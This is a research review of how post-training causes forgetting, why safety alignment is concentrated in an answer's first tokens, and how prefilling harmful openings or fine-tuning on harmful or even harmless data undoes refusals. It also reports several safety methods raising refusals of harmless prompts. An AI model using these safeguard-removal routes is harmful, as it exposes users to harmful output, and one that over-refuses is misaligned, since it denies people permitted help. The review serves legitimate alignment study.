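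The proof assumes a finite set of answers and an exponential family of policies, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. Each fit must also be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. Finally, the proof assumes that at least one policy in the family is always right and that every policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. Taken literally, these two assumptions conflict, because a policy that is always right gives wrong answers no probability, so the theorem makes most sense as a description of a limit.

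In practice, training takes small gradient steps instead of completing each fit, which can change the final model. Suppose a model gives correct answer A a probability of 0.3, correct answer B 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6, and has one adjustable score per answer. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A's score initially rises at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's at only 0.06, so A's lead over B grows.

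| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Reverse KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Nearest policy with 99% accuracy | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Small gradient steps, at 99% accuracy | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Imitating a teacher who prefers B | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.23 |

On-policy training ends fairly near the closest policy, but the policy loses variety. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same loss of variety in a theoretical model of reasoning, where a policy trained without a KL penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

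### Fresh samples matter more than the KL penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured its average loss in performance on the other tasks. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers used for SFT. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models. A negative loss means performance on the other tasks improved.

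| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

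These GRPO runs included a KL penalty with a beta of 0.05. Removing it made little difference to the trade-off, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. On these tasks, then, the penalty preserved little beyond what on-policy training already preserved.

Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on the initial model's own answers, sampling five per prompt and keeping the correct ones. In principle this is rejection sampling, so its target is the always-correct policy closest to the initial model. But a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks and ended at a KL divergence of 39.3 from its starting point. With GRPO, it lost 0.3 points and ended at 4.1.

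A nearby target is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The model probably overfitted a small, fixed set of samples instead of matching the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the SFT model was about as accurate as the one trained on outside answers, and it forgot little or nothing. Developers may get much of the benefit of on-policy training without generating new answers at every step.

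### The dispute over sparse updates

Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning leaves most of the network's weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found this pattern, but they compared models stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away small changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. The weight changes also had full rank under every training method they tried.

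Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a typical training system keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights but rounds them to bfloat16 each time it runs the network. Updates to a weight must add up to more than roughly 1/256 of its size to change the rounded value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, which would take the optimiser about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical reinforcement learning rate of 0.000003. Across several models, about 99% of the gradient entries were non-zero, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

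Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Path Not Taken* that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, and in their tests a higher learning rate removed most of it. But they argue that precision only partly explains the sparsity, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the same parts of a given model. They compared five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on different data and with different algorithms. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two versions, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

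Rounding could also produce some of this overlap. Smaller weights need smaller updates before their stored values change, and all five versions started with the same small weights. Either way, sparse updates are a poor explanation for retained ability, since the 32-bit models performed just as well without them.

### Where the KL rule fails

Chen and colleagues tested the link between KL and forgetting in their two smallest models and found a correlation of 0.52. The correlation may be weak partly because they pooled tasks on which KL has very different scales. After SFT, the Llama model's KL was 48 on general knowledge and 1,255 on arithmetic, but it lost 28.9 and 24.2 points on other tasks. But even within a single task, SFT on outside answers sometimes produced a higher KL than SFT on the model's own answers, yet caused less forgetting.

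*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports mixed results as well. A larger KL correlated with more forgetting in both models tested on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on a biomedical dataset. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so these results are weak evidence against the rule, but they give it little support outside the original experiments.

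The rule has a theoretical gap because it measures KL on prompts from the new task, which does not limit how much the model forgets on old ones. KL on the old prompts does give a limit, because the probability of any outcome can differ between two policies by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. If the KL on old prompts averages 0.02 nats, accuracy on them can fall by at most 10 percentage points.

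*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this argument for reinforcement learning and concludes that a KL penalty on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. The new-task rule can still work in practice when changes to the model's answers on the new task produce fairly proportional changes in its answers on old tasks.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the rule more directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using either reinforcement learning or SFT. The reinforcement learning model retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, although its KL divergence from the original was larger. The researchers also searched each model for a circuit, a subset of attention heads (the network parts that move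 information between tokens) sufficient for its answers. The reinforcement learning model kept about 68% of the original circuit's heads and the SFT model about 52%.

This is not a clean test of the rule, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one and studied only one model. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so a larger total KL is to be expected. It is more surprising that further training could restore some of what the model had lost during SFT.

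The circuit figures also need careful interpretation, because large circuits overlap by chance. The original circuit and the one found after reinforcement learning each contained about half of all the heads, and two random halves would share about half their heads. Chance would produce an overlap with the original of about 51% after reinforcement learning and 46% after SFT, where the circuit was smaller. The difference in size therefore accounts for about 5 of the 16 points separating the two methods. The circuits were also found using chemistry questions, so they are not direct evidence about the heads that support the older abilities.

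### The target, old data and the teacher

Later theoretical work puts less weight on distance and more on what the training data reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, represent a model as a mixture that gives a share β of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new behaviour. (This β is not the KL coefficient.) If the two behaviours don't overlap and SFT uses only new data, the loss is

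ln(1/(1 − β)) + a term that does not depend on β.

The first part is 1.39 when β is 0.75, and it falls to zero as β does. Training therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model represents it perfectly. If a share λ of the training data comes from the old behaviour, the best β becomes λ, so replaying old data keeps the model from losing that behaviour completely.

They prove that reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour, but they assume its target already includes that behaviour, so they are partly comparing two targets as well as two methods. The mixture also leaves out prompts. A real model can learn new answers to new questions without making its answers to old questions less likely. When it does forget, it is because the same weights produce both.

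Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. In their theory, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher demonstrates. Either method causes forgetting if another task needs a strategy that training has suppressed.

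Cheng and colleagues took their SFT answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some, and they suggest that the teacher's answers suited Qwen better. Chen and colleagues used a Llama teacher, yet Llama 8B forgot more than Qwen 7B on all three training tasks, which does not fit that explanation well. Cheng and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, which could explain some of the difference between the methods.

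*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that imitating a teacher's style can cause errors even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose a teacher always writes "yes" in one way but spreads "no" evenly over several wordings. SFT gives the single "yes" wording a bonus. If the meaning of a question favours "no" by 0.5 points, a style bonus of 1 makes "yes" the highest-scoring answer.

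Reinforcement learning avoids this in their model because the reward is the same for every correct wording. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simple linear classifier that starts with perfect accuracy and no preference between wordings. Real language models start with strong preferences about wording, so the result identifies one cause of forgetting but doesn't show how much forgetting it explains.

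### Measured alignment taxes

Most of these experiments taught models skills such as mathematics, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what models lose in safety training in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. With DPO, Llama's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.7, but its instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 41.2. Qwen's StrongReject score rose less, from 44.8 to 63.6, and its instruction-following score fell by about one point. The reference model in the DPO loss did not prevent Llama's drop in instruction following.

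To reduce the tax, Sun and colleagues control the direction of each update. They take small sets of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and calculate which way the weights would move to change performance on each. They then remove those directions from the safety gradient g:

g' = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to protect. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4). For a small enough step, this leaves performance on the general data unchanged. The protected directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every few steps. About 100 to 200 examples per direction were enough in the DPO tests.

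The next table shows results for Llama after SFT followed by DPO, with several ways of reducing the tax. Merging averages the trained weights with the original ones, which moves the model back towards its starting point.

| Method | StrongReject | Instruction following | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With merging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
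| With general data added | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| With LoRA | 99.9 | 16.8 | 61.2 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Merging recovered most of the lost instruction following but lost more than a third of the safety gain. Projection recovered somewhat less but kept most of the safety gain. LoRA lost the most capability, even though it restricted the weight updates the most. In these results, the direction of an update seems to matter at least as much as its size or rank.

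Projection made DPO alone much less effective in Llama, lowering its StrongReject score from 97.7 to 85.9. It also lengthened an SFT run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though adding general data instead took over 4 hours. Projection protects only the abilities represented in its general data, and only approximately.

### Does the on-policy advantage carry over to safety?

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test so far. In its method, OPSA, the model being trained (the student) answers a prompt. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) reads the same prompt and answer, with an added instruction about safety. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student never sees the instruction, so it has to learn to behave more safely without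 it.

They compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One, SafeChain, trains on answers from a larger outside model. The other, ThinkSafe, trains on safe answers that the original model wrote when told to refuse harmful requests. The safety score below also penalises refusals of harmless requests, and both columns are averages over the five models.

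| Method | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

The alignment tax on reasoning fell from 4.5 points with an outside teacher to 3.5 with the model's own fixed answers and 0.4 with on-policy training. This order is consistent with the experiments on skills. But after OPSA, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 20.8% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

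Fu and colleagues' comparison of OPSA with ThinkSafe doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training, because the methods differ in more than the source of the answers. OPSA learns from the teacher's full probability distribution at every token, while ThinkSafe learns only from the words in its saved answers. Fu and colleagues also searched 30 instructions for OPSA to find those that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. Isolating the effect would require giving both methods the same teacher and the same token-by-token loss.

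On harmless prompts, OPSA also applies something close to an explicit KL penalty. The teacher for these prompts is a frozen copy of the model instructed to be helpful, so training keeps the student close to the original model's behaviour on ordinary requests. This addresses the weakness of measuring KL only on the new task. Staying close on harmful prompts would guarantee little about mathematics or coding, because harmful prompts have so little in common with prompts in those areas.

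On-policy training can still cause unnecessary change if the teacher differs from the student in ways unrelated to the task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) divides the forward KL from the original model into a part due to the change in success rate and a part due to changes in which successful answers and which failures the model produces. A teacher that succeeds in a different style increases the second part. The paper assumes the KL rule when it links this increase to extra forgetting, so it isn't independent evidence for the rule.

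The results on skills therefore carry over only partly to safety. On-policy training seems to lower the alignment tax, but no one has shown in these safety experiments that KL divergence predicts the size of that tax. The theory also assumes that the reward is always right, but judgements of harm can be wrong. On-policy training needs a model that already produces the wanted behaviour some of the time, as the chat and reasoning models in these tests did.

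Closeness to the original model can also preserve harmful abilities along with useful ones.

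## Why safety training changes mostly the first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow if it changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal. After those tokens, the trained model continues a text much as the pretrained model would.

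Researchers compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test the effect of these openings alone, the researchers wrote the start of a refusal for the pretrained models, which had no safety training, and let them complete the answer. They used GPT-4 to judge the results.

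| Opening supplied to the pretrained model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When their answers began with the longest refusal opening, the pretrained models were nearly as safe as the chat models. They had presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to do what was asked. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such an opening likely.

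### Measuring KL divergence token by token

To find where in an answer two models differ, we give both the same prompt x and the same first t − 1 tokens of an answer y, and compare their probabilities for the next token:

KL_t = Σ π(v | x, y_<t) × ln( π(v | x, y_<t) / π_ref(v | x, y_<t) ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Averaging KL_t over many answers gives a profile of the change by position. If the trained model wrote the answers, the averages add up to the reverse KL that RLHF penalises.

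Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards comply with the 330 harmful requests, producing answers that a safe model would hardly ever write. They then compared each chat model with its pretrained version, token by token, on those answers. The KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later, which they describe as safety training using most of its KL "budget" at the start.

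A profile computed on harmful answers measures how the model would behave if such an answer were already under way. RLHF's KL penalty gives these situations almost no weight, because the trained model rarely reaches them. In an extreme case, the model could be certain to finish a harmful answer once its first token appears, both before and after training. Training could still reduce the probability of the whole answer to zero by reducing the probability of that first token to zero.

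Some words occur mostly at the start of answers, so a high divergence on the word "I" might be due to its position. To isolate the effect of the token itself, Fu and colleagues take the token's average divergence and subtract the average divergence at the positions where it appears.

### Why the first tokens are a cheap place to change

One explanation for shallow alignment is the pressure to stay close to the reference model. Take the model that refuses a harmful request with probability 0.2, and suppose its first token determines whether it refuses. Raising the refusal rate to 0.9 takes at least 1.15 nats of reverse KL, and the model can reach this minimum by changing only the first token's probabilities. Changing later tokens too would increase the divergence without increasing the reward.

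Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a more general version for training that reduces expected harm under a KL penalty. The reward produces a gradient at a given position only if the choice of token there changes the harm expected from the finished answer, given the text so far. Once the text determines how harmful the answer will be, later tokens can't change that, so the gradient from the reward is exactly zero. Young calls the last position where a token can still change the expected harm the harm horizon. When the pressure against harm is weak, the KL divergence at each position is at most roughly proportional to how much information that token gives about the final harm.

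In this proof, the gradient vanishes beyond the horizon because of the reward, not the KL penalty. Removing the penalty would therefore not create a gradient at later tokens, though they might still change a little because all positions share the same weights.

Whether an answer will be harmful is also not always settled so early. Suppose the reference model, after starting a harmful answer, turns back and refuses once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for this recovery and 0 for a completed harmful answer. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of recovery would be about 22,000 times the reference model's, so it would recover 96% of the time. The exact optimum of the RLHF objective would then be deeply aligned, even with the KL penalty.

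In practice, safety training may never teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. RLHF trains on the model's own answers, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from. In SFT, people writing example answers would not naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Qi and colleagues give both reasons, and neither depends on a KL penalty.

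### A refusal that continues by itself

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., June 2026) offers an explanation that also works without a penalty. It defines autoregressive consistency as a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun. The proof uses a strict form of this, in which the pretrained model gives every token after some early position in an answer a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.

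In SFT, the push on the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a pretrained model gives the five words of "I cannot fulfill your request" probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.98, each given the words before it. The pushes are proportional to 0.95, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02. The first two words receive 84% of the total because the model already gives the other three high probabilities once the sentence has begun.

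The proof first shows that when one token is almost certain, small changes in the scores barely affect the probabilities. The squared size of the matrix that describes this effect is less than 2ε. Late tokens are almost certain, so they contribute little to the gradient in both DPO and SFT. An update driven by the early tokens also leaves the late tokens' probabilities nearly unchanged. After one training step the model is still almost as consistent as before, so the argument can be repeated for the next step.

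SFT has no KL penalty, so if this account is right, safety training can be shallow even without explicit pressure to stay close to the original model. But the theorem's assumptions are strong. When Lyu and colleagues measured consistency in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this "soft" consistency and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible.

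That average is too low for the proof to be useful, though. With ε at 0.5, the proof limits the squared size of that matrix to 2ε, or 1, but the squared size can't exceed 0.5 for any set of probabilities, so the limit rules nothing out. The average may mix nearly certain tokens with open choices, and the argument applies only to the nearly certain ones. A long refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones, so even weak pushes on each late token could add up.

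The theorem also assumes that the total update is small, since the learning rate it allows shrinks as the number of training steps grows. It proves that sufficiently small updates are shallow, but not that larger ones would be. Staying close to the original model is therefore still part of the explanation, even though the loss doesn't penalize moving away from it.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that gradients concentrate on early tokens under SFT, RLHF and DPO, but attributes this partly to later tokens depending on longer stretches of context, which dilutes the signal. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut off the answers in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what was left. They conclude that the signal distinguishing preferred answers often lies in the early tokens,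 so the data themselves may lead training to change mostly the first words.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The original KL profiles cannot distinguish between these accounts, because they come from finished chat models. Developers typically train such models with both SFT and preference-based methods, and Llama-2's full training pipeline is not public.

A direct test would be to train several copies of one pretrained model to the same refusal rate, some using SFT with no penalty and others using reinforcement learning at several values of beta, including zero. If the change were just as concentrated in the first tokens without a penalty, the penalty would not be necessary for shallow alignment. If the change spread into later tokens as beta fell, the penalty would be at least part of the cause.

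Researchers could also vary how predictable the refusals are. A refusal that gives reasons specific to the request is harder to predict from its first words than a stock apology. If autoregressive consistency is the cause, SFT on these specific refusals should change later tokens more. If the KL explanation is right, it should make little difference, provided that the reward treats all refusals alike.

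Both tests should measure depth using the same harmful answers. Otherwise, a model that had only learned a new style of refusal might look deeply aligned.

### Training models to recover from a bad start

If training is shallow because models never see a harmful opening followed by a refusal, developers can add such examples. Qi and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model trained on the refusal alone half the time, and otherwise on text with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer placed directly before the refusal. To protect the model's other abilities, they also trained it on its original answers to ordinary requests.

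The training made the model diverge more from the pretrained model on the later tokens of harmful answers. When the researchers supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model produced harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases and the retrained model in 3% to 5%. The retrained model also better resisted manipulated inputs, another weakness of shallowly aligned models. Retraining slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

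This is good evidence that the choice of examples can determine how deep safety training goes. But the loss had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a strong penalty would have prevented the change. Qi and colleagues also link shallow alignment to how easily later fine-tuning reverses it, and suggest protecting the first tokens during that fine-tuning.

A model trained in this way may learn to recover only from the kind of bad start it was trained on. When Lyu and colleagues placed harmful text partway through a refusal, a similarly trained model went on to produce harmful content in 18% to 34% of cases, compared with 4% to 21% when the harmful text came first. They then trained a model to recover at many different points in an answer, choosing the points where it was most likely to continue harmfully. This lowered the rate for harmful text placed partway through a refusal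 to between 3% and 6%, and left the rate for harmful text placed first much the same. They conclude that a model should learn to break off a harmful answer wherever it begins, and that extending safety training further into the answer is not enough by itself.

Young derives a similar remedy from his theory. He adds a penalty when the model is unlikely to follow a harmful opening with a word that turns back towards refusal. Beyond the harm horizon, this raises the log-odds of recovery at position t by μ × γ^(t−1), where μ is the strength of the penalty and γ makes it fade with depth. If the pretrained model would recover with probability 0.01, setting μ to 5 with no fading (γ = 1) raises that probability to 0.60 at every position. With γ at 0.99, it is only about 0.06 at the hundredth token. Deeper protection therefore requires more divergence from the pretrained model, about 2.1 nats at each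 position without fading.

A high KL divergence shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has become safer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures this more directly, by how much the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer falls after training. At positions 20 to 100, the average fall was 3.3 with standard training, which makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with a staged curriculum, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely. The first figure suggests that standard training may have some effect on later tokens too.

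### Large changes on harmful requests and small ones elsewhere

Reasoning models can assess a request before they answer it, so safety training can change that assessment as well as the opening of the answer. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training often fails because models reject harmful requests without reasoning deeply about them.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Another language model scored each answer on whether the reasoning included an assessment of the request's safety, the text contained no harmful content, the answer agreed with the reasoning, and the answer offered useful alternatives. The models also trained on mathematics, coding and general questions. Like the gradient projection described earlier, the method removed any part of the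 safety gradient that conflicted with reasoning.

The trained model's token-by-token KL divergence from the original model was high on safety prompts and stayed high through the answer, but it was very low on general prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Within that average, the score on one coding test fell further, from 39.8 to 33.7.

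Training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The version with these scores refused 48% of them, up from 5% before training. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 22%, with a small loss of safety. Average KL on general prompts can therefore be low even when the model's behavior changes a lot on these prompts.

Sun, Liu and colleagues kept a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001 for the smaller models and 0.01 for the largest, too small to keep the optimum near the reference model. Their results show that deep change is possible under a weak penalty, but not what would happen under a strong one. Some of the sustained divergence probably also comes from the models learning to write out a safety assessment.

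*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps the change near the start of the answer. The model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, states a decision to comply or refuse, and only then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision. The resulting KL divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Even before training, the model always gave a safe reply when the researchers set the decision to refuse, much as a pretrained model tends to continue a refusal someone else has started.

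In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score on five safety tests from 59.9 to 90.4 and left general ability about the same. But excessive refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. When Ma and colleagues removed the explicit decision but kept the assessment, safety fell more than in any of their other comparisons. A change to a short stretch of text can be effective if the model uses that stretch to make a decision that determines the rest of the answer.

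These results suggest that developers should control where a model changes as well as how much. A single KL penalty applied to every token can't do this. *EOPSA* (2026) examines the tokens on which a model and its safety-instructed teacher disagree most. Safety-related tokens make up 29.0% of them but account for 48.3% of the total divergence, and most of the others relate to style. The paper reports that training on all of them makes reasoning worse.

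*SafeSteer* (2026) likewise applies its training loss only to a small set of safety tokens. The training still affects other tokens, because they share the same weights and because probabilities must add up to 1, so making a refusal word more likely makes other words less likely.

### How much of alignment is a change of style?

Shallow alignment is related to an older idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after fine-tuning a model called LIMA on a small set of examples. They held that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it what form its answers to users should take. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* connects this hypothesis to evidence that alignment mostly changes early tokens and words that mark style. The two ideas are still distinct, because a model could adopt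 a new style throughout a long answer, or its first word could reflect a new and careful judgement about the request.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that people have defended the hypothesis in three different ways, by showing that a pretrained model can be adapted with few examples, few changed parameters, or only a well-designed prompt. It argues that words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague to show whether these findings support the same claim, and proposes a definition based on task complexity.

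Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part. They froze everything in a pretrained model except its output layer, which turns the final internal state into scores for the next token. They then trained a correction to that layer to match the chat version's probabilities as closely as possible. They counted whatever the correction could reproduce as superficial, because the network's internal processing had not changed.

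| Llama-2 model | Harmful answers | Toxicity score | Mathematics accuracy | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.037 | 0.34 |
| 7B, new output layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.140 | 0.66 |
| 7B, chat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.230 | 0.68 |
| 13B, pretrained | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.23 |
| 13B, new output layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.226 | 0.55 |
| 13B, chat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.324 | 0.71 |

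The new output layer reproduced the whole safety gain, but on average only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one word problem, the model with the new layer copied the chat model's step-by-step style but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Consistent with this, the KL divergence between the pretrained and chat models was largest over roughly the first ten tokens, and the new layer removed almost all of that early difference but was less effective on later tokens.

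These percentages depend on what counts as superficial. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, and it can use anything the pretrained model has already computed about a request, including whether it is harmful. The safety result therefore suggests that the pretrained model already had the information needed to refuse, and alignment only had to connect that information to the right words. Neither the chat model nor the new layer gave any harmful answers on the test, so it can't show whether one would handle harder cases better. The main results cover only Llama-2 models, which lack the long safety reasoning that newer methods train.

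## How easily later fine-tuning undoes trained behaviour, and whether small changes are to blame

If safety training changes little more than how an answer begins, later fine-tuning may only have to change the first few words to undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on 100 harmful examples and measured how quickly its safety behaviour broke down. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before this fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its probabilities shifted most over the first few tokens of the answer. Those tokens also produced the largest gradients, because the safety-trained model had given compliant openings such low probabilities.

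### Harmless training can be enough

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar losses after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They used two 2024 chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each as released and after extra safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Extra safety training | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
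|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama | SFT, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama | SFT, 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Llama | DPO | 0 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen | SFT, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| Qwen | SFT, 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 |

Nearly all the damage to safety came from the first 100 examples. The fine-tuning also damaged general ability. The released Llama model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, close to the 25 it would get by guessing. Qwen after 100 examples separates the two effects more clearly, since its knowledge score fell only from 74.3 to 69.7 while its harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

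Guo and colleagues argue that safety is more fragile than other trained abilities, because the same 100 examples did much less harm to performance on science questions and news recall. This comparison is weak because only Qwen's news recall had improved much with training. It rose from 32.1 to 39.4, then fell to 37.9 after the 100 examples, so in that one case a trained ability did last better than safety. Llama scored 92.6 on the science questions before any training on them and 90.9 afterwards, so it had no trained gain to lose.

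Later fine-tuning can evidently undo a useful skill as well as a refusal. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 56.6% to 73.0%. After later fine-tuning on code, the score fell to 42.3%, well below its original level.

Newer models show the problem too. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 model, on several kinds of data. Every kind, including conversation summaries and school mathematics, made the models' answers to harmful requests more harmful, although the harmless data did less damage. Qwen3 is the newest model family in these experiments, none of which tested a leading model of 2026.

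### A thin wrapper over old abilities

Such fast reversals may happen partly because fine-tuning leaves the old ability in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using very small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They trained a model to count how often certain letters, mainly "a", appear in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could answer correctly by counting "a" as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper.

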